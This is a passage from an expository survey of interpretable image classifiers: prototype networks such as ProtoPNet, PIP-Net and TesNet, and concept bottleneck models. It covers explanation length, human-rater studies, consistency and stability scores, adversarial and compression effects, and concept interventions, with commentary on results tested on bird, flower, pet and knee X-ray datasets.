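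The second variant combines a patch's distances to several prototypes. If two prototypes are 0.5 apart and a patch is 0.3 from one and 0.4 from the other, the patch lies where two spheres meet, inside a ball of radius 0.24. Each further distance can shrink the ball. In both variants, the algorithm adds pairs until the prediction follows from them, then checks each pair and drops it if the prediction still follows without it.

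The two CIFAR datasets allow the fairest comparison because the encoder produced a single patch per image, so a pair gives the user as much information as a score. The triangle inequality shortened the average list from 41.4 to 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 896.6 to 323.2 on CIFAR-100. A large part of the top-k list was therefore needed only to exclude combinations that the distances make impossible. The ball method shortened the lists less, to 20.2 and 672.9.

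In a test on five CUB photographs per species, the triangle variant needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 possible pairs for correct predictions and all of them for wrong ones. Soria and colleagues compare the 671 pairs with an adjusted top-k figure of 10,632, the average of 217 scores multiplied by the 49 patches. The adjustment counts the comparisons behind each score, but someone reading the top-k list sees only 217 numbers, so the distance-based explanation is about three times as long for them. The ball method did not finish within two days on CUB.

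### Five kinds of network

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues applied the top-k algorithm to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, PIP-Net and two networks that measure similarity differently, TesNet and a Gaussian variant of ProtoPNet. TesNet, which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the directions of patches and prototypes and trains its prototypes to represent concepts that do not overlap. The Gaussian variant gives each prototype a width as well as a position, and measures a patch's distance from the prototype's centre relative to that width. The same distance therefore counts as a worse match for a narrow prototype than for a wide one.

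The algorithm hardly changes, since it needs only the scores, the weights and the lowest score each network can produce. These are the results on CUB, with the spread across photographs after the ± sign:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the list | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 15.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 30.5% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2.3% |
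| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 2.9% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 4.7% |

PIP-Net's short lists fit its design. Nauta and colleagues found only about ten of its prototypes in a typical bird photograph, so once the list includes those, the limit on the remaining scores is probably close to zero. ProtoPool's short lists are less impressive. They are short because the model has only about 220 prototypes, and a sufficient list contains nearly a third of them.

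The spreads for PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian network are at least about twice their averages. Since every list has at least one prototype, a minority of photographs must need very long lists, and the majority probably need shorter lists than the average. Half of TesNet's predictions could have quite short explanations even though its average is 58 prototypes. Medians would have been more informative.

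TesNet was also the most accurate of the five, so a shorter list did not come at the cost of accuracy on CUB. But the ranking changes on the two other datasets:

| Network | Flowers: list | Flowers: accuracy | Pets: list | Pets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 ± 254 | 82.8% | 99 ± 72 | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net | 135 ± 29 | 80.5% | 131 ± 13 | 88.7% |
| TesNet | 295 ± 166 | 81.9% | about 16 | 93.2% |
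| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 ± 237 | 72.8% | 63 ± 34 | 87.5% |

The figure of 16 comes from a reported share of 4.4% and assumes that TesNet had ten prototypes per breed, as its other results imply. On flowers, TesNet needs more prototypes than ProtoPNet, and on pets, PIP-Net has the longest lists of the four models. Soria and colleagues could not train ProtoPool on either dataset.

PIP-Net does better on pets with a method that uses its sparse weights. The list of prototypes starts with every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score. Any prototype not in the list can have a presence score of at most 1. Suppose sparrow, the predicted class, has 3 points, and the prototypes in the list give finch 1 point. If finch also has a weight of 4 for a crest prototype that is not in the list, finch could reach 5 points. Adding the crest prototype, which has a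 presence score of 0.05, lowers finch's maximum to 1.2 and rules it out. This method needs 30 prototypes on pets and 103 on flowers, but about 216 on CUB, where it must rule out 199 other classes.

Soria and colleagues write that PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on all three datasets. That does not seem to hold for pets, where TesNet's explanations have about 16 items, about half as many as PIP-Net's best result. They prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible items that a list contains. On pets, a third method for PIP-Net, which uses the fact that each patch's numbers add up to 1, needs 190 pairs, or 0.1% of the possible pairs. The list of 30 prototypes is 4.0% of the prototypes. By relative size, the list of 190 therefore ranks first, although a person would much rather read the list of 30.

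The distance-based variants also have to change for these networks. TesNet's similarity is the cosine of an angle, and only the angle obeys the triangle inequality. If a patch is 30 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 80 degrees from a second, the patch is between 50 and 110 degrees from the second, so their similarity is between −0.34 and 0.64. For the Gaussian network, the algorithm uses each prototype's width to convert scores back into ordinary distances. Both networks exceeded the time limit on CUB with these variants. ProtoPNet finished, but the ball method took an average of 41 minutes per photograph.

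Differences between architectures are hard to interpret because two ProtoPNets can also differ considerably. On CUB, the 2025 network needed 239 prototypes on average and the 2026 network needed 314, although both were about 84% accurate. In October 2025, Soria, Chihani and colleagues tested an earlier ProtoPNet in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*. It was 68% accurate and needed 427 prototypes on average, with 306 for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones. The gap between 18 and 314 is probably too large to be an accident of training, but a gap as small as the one between TesNet's 58 and ProtoPool's 67 could easily disappear with another training run.

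### Insufficient is not the same as misleading

If a list of prototypes passes the algorithm's test, it guarantees the prediction. A list can also guarantee the prediction and still fail the test, because the algorithm considers combinations of scores that no image could produce. For example, it can make a list of three woodpecker prototypes fail by giving all ten albatross prototypes a score of 3.89. A photograph that looked that much like an albatross and still strongly matched three woodpecker prototypes would be very unusual.

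*Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* nevertheless claims that every explanation ProtoPNet gave also matches samples that the network assigns to a different class. The calculation shows only that such scores are consistent with the list. The network and the second photograph in the penguin example are both invented, and neither the 2025 experiments nor the later ones produce a real photograph to replace the invented one.

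Such a photograph would be hard to find under the strict definition, which requires the scores in the list to match exactly, because two ordinary photographs are unlikely to agree on all ten. It would be more useful to find photographs with roughly the same top ten prototypes and count how often the network assigns them to different species. If that happened for one photograph in 1,000, ten prototypes would be a good but not certain guide to the prediction, whereas if it happened for one in five, the explanations would be seriously misleading. The averages of 239 and 314 are compatible with either result.

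Soria and colleagues' more modest claim that a short list of prototypes usually does not prove the prediction is well supported for ProtoPNet on CUB. This matters if someone has to justify an individual decision from the explanation alone. The top few prototypes may still be enough for a birdwatcher who wants to know what the network mainly relied on.

The length of a sufficient list also depends partly on how many unnecessary prototypes the network contains. Soria and colleagues blame the long lists on a "disorganized" latent space, in which prototypes of different species are not clearly separated. This may be part of the cause, but the number of prototypes matters too. In the woodpecker example, a rival with ten prototypes at 3.89 points each could have 38.9 points. With four, it could have at most 15.6, less than the 16.9 the woodpecker gets from its top three. Soria and colleagues left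 their networks unpruned and acknowledge that removing or merging prototypes would shorten all the lists. For instance, no list from ProtoPShare's 400-prototype version could need more than 400 entries.

Even a complete list does not show that the similarity scores reflect real resemblance. The October 2025 paper states that its guarantee assumes the image is encoded properly. With enough scores, a user can prove that the final step must choose red-bellied woodpecker, but the proof would still be valid if the patch that matched the woodpecker's head showed bark.

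## Whether matched parts look alike to people

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the claim "this looks like that", but the network measures likeness as a distance between lists of numbers. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) challenges two parts of this claim with one experiment each. The first part is that people should find two patches similar if ProtoPNet scores them as similar, and the second is the reverse. Later researchers used human raters and part labels to measure how reliable the matches are on ordinary photographs.

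### Moving a match with noise or compression

In the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly, such as one in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They used gradient descent to design noise that lowered the prototype's similarity to the head and raised it somewhere else in the photograph. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the photograph looked the same to a person. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received, and the network still predicted the right species.

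To measure how often this works, the researchers tested it on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted a photograph as a success if they could move at least one of the five matches. As a remedy, they tried adversarial training, which adds crafted noise to the training photographs so that the network learns to resist it.

| Encoder | Training | Photographs with a moved match | Accuracy on CUB |
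|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

Adversarial training removes most of the problem but lowers accuracy by about 20 points, which few users would accept. The figures for ordinary training somewhat overstate how fragile a single match is, because one success in five was enough to count. Designing the noise requires full access to the network, so the experiment is weak evidence about unaltered photographs.

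In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all the photographs of those species as JPEG files, and trained ProtoPNet on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. This is closer to everyday conditions, because a dataset that combines photographs from different sources could contain a similar mixture by accident. People barely notice the compression, but when the network received the uncompressed version of a test photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply and the best-matching prototypes often changed.

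With a ResNet-18, accuracy on the whole test set fell from 80.2% to 44.8%. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the species with compressed training photographs must have fallen by about 71 points. The network had evidently learned to recognise those species largely by the traces of compression, which was reasonable given its training data. The explanations showed users matching parts of birds, with no sign that the network relied on compression.

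This problem is easier to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, the ResNet-18 version reached 74.7% accuracy on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The top prototypes' scores also became much steadier, though not completely steady. However, this fix works only for disturbances the designer has anticipated.

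### Asking people about the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a network's predictions. They recruited 50 online workers for each study and compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps. GradCAM produces one for an ordinary network, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was right. They did not see the species names, so they could not rely on what they knew about birds. The table gives the results on CUB. Its last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

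| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence for what one already believes. People doubted wrong predictions most often with ProtoPNet, but they were much better at picking the right class out of four with a plain heat map. This result counts against the argument that similar cases are more informative to users than highlighted regions. The heat map's advantage may not extend to the network's mistakes, though, because accuracy with GradCAM heat maps fell to 26.4% on photographs that the network got wrong, about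 the same as guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run that version of the task for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

ProtoTree scored low because participants had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. They could follow a decision tree, and answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, where a negative value apparently means agreement. Neither was statistically significant, and they conclude that people and the network judge similarity differently. But their p-values fit a sample of only ten points, probably one for each of a species' ten prototypes, and with ten points even a correlation of 0.6 would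 not be significant. People and the network therefore clearly differ for ProtoTree, but the ProtoPNet result is compatible with moderate agreement.

Participants still liked having explanations. Before switching to a network without explanations, they wanted it to be more accurate by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE's design. They argue that people differ in how they use rating scales for vague ideas such as similarity, and that HIVE hid the similarity scores that the network uses. They also object to ProtoPNet's rectangles. In one of their examples, the network responded to patches of background around the bird, but the rectangle enclosing those patches also contained much of the bird. Their own studies outlined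 only the area where the response exceeded 70%.

The study covered six networks, all with a ResNet-18 encoder, trained on birds, cars and a set of seven kinds of cat and dog. Among them, Deformable ProtoPNet splits each prototype into pieces that can shift relative to each other, and SPARROW adds losses that push prototypes to be distinct and narrow in scope. Online workers first judged whether each prototype marked a relevant part of the subject and little else. They then judged whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing. Finally, they saw the ten best matches for a photograph and guessed which class the network had predicted.

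| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Predicted class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column is the most direct test of "this looks like that", and no network reached 50% on it. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction, so weaker matches further down the list do not explain the low figures. The exact percentages are harder to interpret. Workers saw two matches side by side and could choose one, both or neither, so they may have passed over a fairly good match because the other was better. The study also has no human-made matches to show how high a score could go.

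Davoodi and colleagues attribute the low similarity to how the networks learn. A photograph only has to be closer to its own class's prototypes than to those of other classes, so it can still be far from all of them. When they trained TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven kinds of cat and dog, it reached about 88% accuracy, although the matched parts looked very different from each other.

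Participants could have achieved the much better results in the last column without looking at the pictures. Each match came with its class number and a relative confidence, so they could find the answer by seeing which number came up most often and with the highest confidence. The scores show that people can follow ProtoPNet's tally. With ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes at once, people guessed right less than half the time.

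Davoodi and colleagues included only photographs for which the ten best prototypes alone gave the same prediction as the full network. This test is milder than the guarantee that Soria and colleagues require. ProtoPNet kept most of its predictions on CUB, while ProtoPool kept only 12%, or 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes. This is hard to reconcile with Soria and colleagues' finding that, on average, about 67 of ProtoPool's prototypes are enough to guarantee a prediction. The two groups trained their networks separately, which may explain some of the difference.

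### Consistency and stability

Studies with people are slow to repeat for every new network. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, defined two scores that need only CUB's labels for 15 body parts. The first step for both is to draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point where a prototype matches best and note which labelled parts lie inside it.

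The consistency score measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same part. For a prototype of species k, let aᵢ be the share of the test photographs of species k in which part i lies in the box. The prototype is consistent if

max aᵢ ≥ 0.8

and the network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent. Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 27 of them has a share of 0.9 and is consistent. One whose box contains the wing in 12, the belly in 10 and the feet in 8 reaches only 0.4.

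The stability score measures whether the match stays on the same parts when random noise changes the photograph slightly. For each prototype, it is the share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the noise, and the network's score is the average over all prototypes. These are the results with a ResNet-34:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
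|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

With the other four encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 21.2% to 31.6%. Most of its prototypes therefore do not consistently match the same part of the bird, even in images of their own species. Hoffmann and colleagues' result also extends to random noise, which made almost half of ProtoPNet's matches gain or lose a labelled part in the stability test.

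A prototype can look consistent by landing anywhere near the head, because the box covers about a tenth of the photograph and the beak, forehead, crown and eye lie close together. A part that the bird often hides, such as a leg, may never reach the 80% threshold. The consistency formula also assumes that each prototype belongs to one species, which fits ProtoTree and ProtoPool poorly. The stability score is stricter, because a shift of a few pixels can push one labelled part out of the box and count as a failure.

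Still, the scores help to interpret Davoodi and colleagues' study. People in that study approved of 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes, yet only 10% to 22% of them are consistent. A prototype can be a clear picture of a bird's head but match wings and feet in other photographs, so people learn little about what a network's prototypes match by looking through them. TesNet does well in both studies.

To raise ProtoPNet's scores, Huang and colleagues replaced the distance with an inner product and added a loss that makes the prototypes of a species differ from each other. Together with new training settings, these changes raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%. They then removed all the weights between prototypes and other species, so that a species' score is a weighted average of its own ten similarity scores, and consistency rose to 67.5%. They removed these weights because a wing prototype for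 the chipping sparrow would otherwise have to score low on the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow. They also report that refitting ProtoPNet's final layer can give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a close match lowers the score of the species in the picture. Their version prevents this and makes the final step much shorter.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains in both scores for most encoders, using three prototypes per class. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with exact part labels, to compare prototype networks. It also proposes a score for the fraction of the total prediction that comes from the prototypes a user sees.

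### Where the evidence for a match comes from

All these tests depend on the highlighted region being accurate, although a latent patch can depend on pixels far outside it. The area that can affect a patch grows with depth, because each 3 by 3 convolution includes neighbouring positions and each halving of the grid doubles the distance in pixels that later convolutions cover. In a ResNet-34, this area would be 899 pixels wide, four times the width of the photograph, so every patch can depend on every pixel. Vision transformers combine information from all positions in every layer.

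Huang and colleagues computed how similar each position was to every other in an early layer, where each position still depends on a small area of the photograph, and again in the last layer. They then compared the two patterns of similarity on a scale where 100% means identical. The agreement was 12.4% for a ResNet-34 and 9.8% for a VGG-19, so the last layer had lost much of the photograph's spatial structure.

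Their third change to ProtoPNet adds a loss that penalises differences between the two patterns. Agreement rose to 70.8% with the ResNet-34 and 30.5% with the VGG-19. Some increase was certain because training directly optimised for it. Consistency improved much less, from 67.5% to 70.6% with the ResNet-34. Better spatial alignment seems to help, but it accounted for a small part of the overall gain.

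This is indirect evidence, since two positions can have an unusual relationship and still depend mainly on the pixels beneath them. A more direct test would change only the pixels outside the highlighted region and check whether the score changes. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test this, because they added noise to the regions they wanted to affect. Sacha and colleagues used adversarial examples in 2024 to measure misalignment between the highlighted region and the pixels that affect the score. In 2023, Xu-Darme and colleagues evaluated how faithfully different ways of drawing the region represent ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's matches.

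### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a network's prototypes need to resemble its subject at all. They used ProtoViT, a 2024 network that works like ProtoPNet but has a vision transformer as its encoder. Each prototype has up to four small pieces, and the similarity score is the sum of their cosines, so the maximum is 4.

They trained ProtoViT on CUB in the usual way. They then searched a collection of car photographs for the patch closest to each prototype in the latent space, replaced the prototype with that patch, and refitted the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB.

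| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best encoder, replacing every bird prototype with a piece of a car lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the network recognises a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matches a car's headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

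Although no user would accept such an explanation, the experiment exposes a weakness in projection that applies to real networks. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT search only the prototype's own species for a picture to display, so the picture always shows the right species, whatever the prototype responds to. A plausible picture is therefore weak evidence that the network uses what a person sees in it. High accuracy doesn't establish this either, although Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to be more consistent.

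The experiment does not quite establish Baniecki and Biecek's conclusion that the networks are inherently uninterpretable. The encoder was trained on birds, and the car patches were the closest available to vectors that originally came from birds. The refitted final layer also has 400,000 weights, which may be enough to classify birds by their similarities to almost any 2,000 reference points. Baniecki and Biecek say that the effects of the similarities and of the weights still need to be separated. A version with a few weights per species would be a harder and more informative test.

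PIP-Net has no projection step, so this manipulation does not apply to it. But Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls its training can train it to reverse a medical prediction when an image contains a small mark, while the displayed prototypes stay nearly the same. They also could not reproduce PIP-Net's ability to abstain on unfamiliar images. Their versions, trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, far above the rate PIP-Net's designers had reported. Baniecki and Biecek expect named concepts to be harder to manipulate in these ways, because a person can compare a concept's label with the image.

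### Saying what matched

Some of the matches between birds and cars make sense if a prototype responds only to colour. Blue parts of birds matched blue parts of cars, and red parts matched red ones. A single picture of a blue wing does not reveal this, because the prototype could also be responding to the wing's shape or texture.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) add text to ProtoPNet's matches to explain which visual properties mattered for each match. They make five copies of a photograph and alter one property in each: hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. A property's importance for a match is the original similarity score minus the altered copy's score at the same position. If changing the hue lowers a score from 4.0 to 2.5, hue has an importance of 1.5.

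To describe a prototype in general, they average these differences over all the training photographs, weighting each by the photograph's similarity score. Suppose changing the hue lowers the score by 1.5 in a photograph with a score of 4, and by 0.1 in one with a score of 0.5, where the part is probably absent. The plain average is 0.8. The weighted average is 1.34, which is closer to the effect in the photograph that matches the prototype.

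For a prototype showing red webbed feet, the method gave hue the most importance, though a person might expect the prototype to respond to the webbing. Its best matches from other species also had red feet. Hue mattered little for another prototype that seemed to show a red eye, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Nauta and colleagues also found 63 pairs of identical prototypes among ProtoPNet's 2,000, each pair within a single species, so the network counts some evidence twice.

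The text helps with matches that are real but easy to misread. It cannot show which texture or shape matters, and an altered copy can change more than one property, since smoothing the texture also slightly affects the shape. The text would not have identified the JPEG traces as compression, because compression is not one of the five properties. Nauta and colleagues did not test whether the text helps people. They report that a prototype's scores stay the same on new photographs, but the tiny p-values they give would normally indicate a difference.

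*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reduces the ambiguity by showing several patches for each prototype. Its method, ProtoConcepts, turns each prototype from a point in the latent space into a ball. Every patch inside the ball or on its edge gets the same score, so they all count as equally good examples. After training, the user sees the training patches that lie in the ball. If they show a beak, a wing and a belly in the same shade of blue, the prototype probably stands for the colour.

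Ma and colleagues train these prototypes with two additional losses. The first pulls several prototypes of the correct species towards each training photograph, so that more patches fall inside each ball. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls only the nearest prototype. The second loss penalises large balls, which would otherwise take in unrelated patches. They skip projection and remove any prototype whose ball is empty. Versions of ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool with these changes were about as accurate as the originals on CUB.

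PIP-Net also shows several patches for each prototype, but it picks the highest-scoring ones as illustrations, while ProtoConcepts treats all the patches inside a prototype's ball as interchangeable in its calculation. Neither design forces the patches to look alike, and using a ball does not particularly protect against crafted noise. But if a ball contains a wing, a branch and a foot, the user can see that the prototype has no single meaning, which a picture of the wing alone would hide.

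## The concept bottleneck model of 2020

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first score an image on a list of named concepts and then predict its label from those scores alone. A named concept such as "blue wing" is less ambiguous than a picture of a blue wing. Lampert, Kumar and their co-authors had built systems like this in 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues asked whether a deep network could predict through concepts without losing much accuracy, and whether a person could improve its predictions by correcting wrong concept scores.

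"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes a method that works with almost any network. The method resizes one layer to have one output per concept, and adds a loss that penalises each output for differing from that concept's label. It requires concept labels only for the training images.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model consists of a function g, which turns the image x into concept scores, and a function f, which turns the scores into a label:

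prediction = f(g(x))

Let c be the true concept values, y the true label, and ℓ(a, b) the penalty for predicting a when the truth is b. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions:

| Training | What it minimises over the training images |
|---|---|
| Independent | ℓ(g(x), c) for g, and ℓ(f(c), y) for f |
| Sequential | ℓ(g(x), c) for g, then ℓ(f(g(x)), y) for f with g fixed |
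| Joint | ℓ(f(g(x)), y) + λ ℓ(g(x), c) for both at once |

The concept penalty adds up the errors on all the concepts.

Suppose g often mistakes shadows for stripes. With independent training, f learns only from true concept values, so it relies on "striped back" as if the score were always right. With sequential training, f learns from the scores that g actually produces and can give "striped back" less weight. Joint training can also change g so that the score separates the species better, even if it then fits its name less well. A large λ limits this change and gives nearly the sequential version, while λ close to zero gives an ordinary network. Changing scores in this way is one source of leakage, in which the scores carry useful information that their names do not cover.

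### Knees and birds

The first task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The data, 36,369 observations of 4,172 people, came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Radiologists themselves use the ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to assign the grade. The second task was to identify the 200 species in CUB from 112 attributes.

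Both sets of concept labels have weaknesses that affect the results. A single online worker supplied each CUB label, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. This removes noise, but it also gives males, females and juveniles of a species the same labels even when they look different.

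For eight of the ten knee concepts, radiologists assessed only people whose X-rays reached the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Everyone else got a value of zero. The concept labels therefore depend partly on the arthritis grade they are supposed to help predict.

The table gives the errors on test images. The knee errors are root mean squared errors (RMSE), which measure the typical size of a mistake. The ordinary network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues trained linear probes (classifiers or regressions) to predict the concepts from its internal layers.

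| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the bird data, the joint version's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the independent and sequential versions' error rates were more than six points higher. Koh and colleagues describe the models as comparable to ordinary ones, which is generous for those two versions on the bird data.

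They also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side task, without forcing the species prediction to pass through them. It got the species wrong 16.2% of the time. It learned from the same concept labels as the joint version, so the 3.7-point difference between the two is probably a better estimate of how much the bottleneck raises the error rate on CUB.

An error of 3.4% across 112 attributes is almost four wrong attributes per photograph. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a network that always predicted "absent" would be right about most of them. The F1 score accounts for this by ignoring correctly predicted absences. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe, so the concepts were much easier to read from a network trained to predict them than from one that was not.

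### Fewer labelled images

On the knee task, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird task, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when both were trained on few photographs, and the other versions were less accurate than both at every amount of data.

Each knee image needs ten concept labels as well as a grade, so a quarter of the images requires almost three times as many labels as grading the full set. But a radiologist who is already looking at an X-ray can add concept labels with fairly little extra effort, as Koh and colleagues point out, whereas new X-rays require more patients.

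They also worked out a simple case in which the saving has a mathematical explanation. The image is a list of d random numbers, the k concepts are noisy linear functions of it, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With a very large training set, the independent model's excess error, meaning its error beyond the unavoidable minimum, is at most

(σ²ʏ k/d + σ²ᴄ) / (σ²ʏ + σ²ᴄ)

times that of an ordinary linear model. Here σ²ʏ is the variance of the noise in the label and σ²ᴄ that of the noise in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs, and label noise of 4 against concept noise of 1, the ratio is 1.04/5, or about 0.21. The bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the final answer. If the concepts are much noisier than the label, the ratio is close to 1 and the extra labels gain almost nothing.

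### Correcting a concept

An intervention overwrites a concept score with a corrected value and lets f predict again. Suppose a small bird classifier gives a photograph of a woodpecker these scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red head | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Striped back | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Forked tail | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |

Woodpecker gets 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6 points and cardinal gets 3.6, so the classifier predicts cardinal. A birdwatcher who sees in the photograph that the back is striped can change the score for that concept from 0.3 to 1. Woodpecker then gets 1.8 + 3 − 0.1 = 4.7 points, and the classifier predicts woodpecker. Any score above about 0.63 would have changed the prediction.

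Interventions are appealing in practice because a birdwatcher can correct a concept, such as whether a bird has stripes, without knowing the species. Many more people can recognise stripes than can identify a woodpecker. ProtoPNet, the model introduced in *This Looks Like That*, has no equivalent, because a user who disagrees with a match has no obvious correct value to enter.

An accurate correction can make the prediction worse, though. If the birdwatcher corrected only "red head", raising it from 0.9 to 1, cardinal's incorrect lead would grow from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

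Koh and colleagues simulated the person's corrections by copying the true concept values from the datasets. On the knee data, they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on a separate validation set, then corrected them in that order. The first two corrections lowered the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but it did best once all ten concepts were corrected. Its f had learned from true concept values, so the corrected concepts matched its training input.

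For the joint model on knees, the effect of corrections depended heavily on λ. With λ = 1 they helped, but with λ = 0.01 they slightly increased the error. At the lower value, the scores no longer corresponded well to the named concepts, so a correct value entered by a user would have been on the wrong scale.

In the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour attribute. They chose the groups at random, and accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups. In the sequential and joint versions, f receives each concept's logit instead of its probability. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

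The bird results are optimistic, as the paper acknowledges, because the simulated person never makes a mistake. A less obvious problem is that the "true" attributes are the majority vote for the species, so looking them up requires knowing the species. Each corrected group gives the network part of the answer, and correcting them all would give it the exact list that independent training associates with that species. The paper is also inconsistent about hidden body parts. Their attributes stayed uncorrected according to the main text, but were set to zero according to the appendix, which would indicate to the network that a hidden wing has no colour.

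### Which concept, and who corrects it

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested several ways of choosing which concept to correct next. One simple rule is to correct the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where the network is least certain. In the woodpecker example, this is "striped back", the only concept whose correction changes the prediction. On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with this rule. The gap was smaller when attributes were corrected in groups, with 11 of the 28 groups needed in random order and 7 with the rule.

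Another rule estimates how much the prediction would change if the concept turned out to be present or absent, and weights the two results by their probabilities. It worked best on a dataset of skin images. For k concepts, it requires 2k + 2 calculations with f (226 on CUB), but f is usually small enough that these cost far less than an expert's time.

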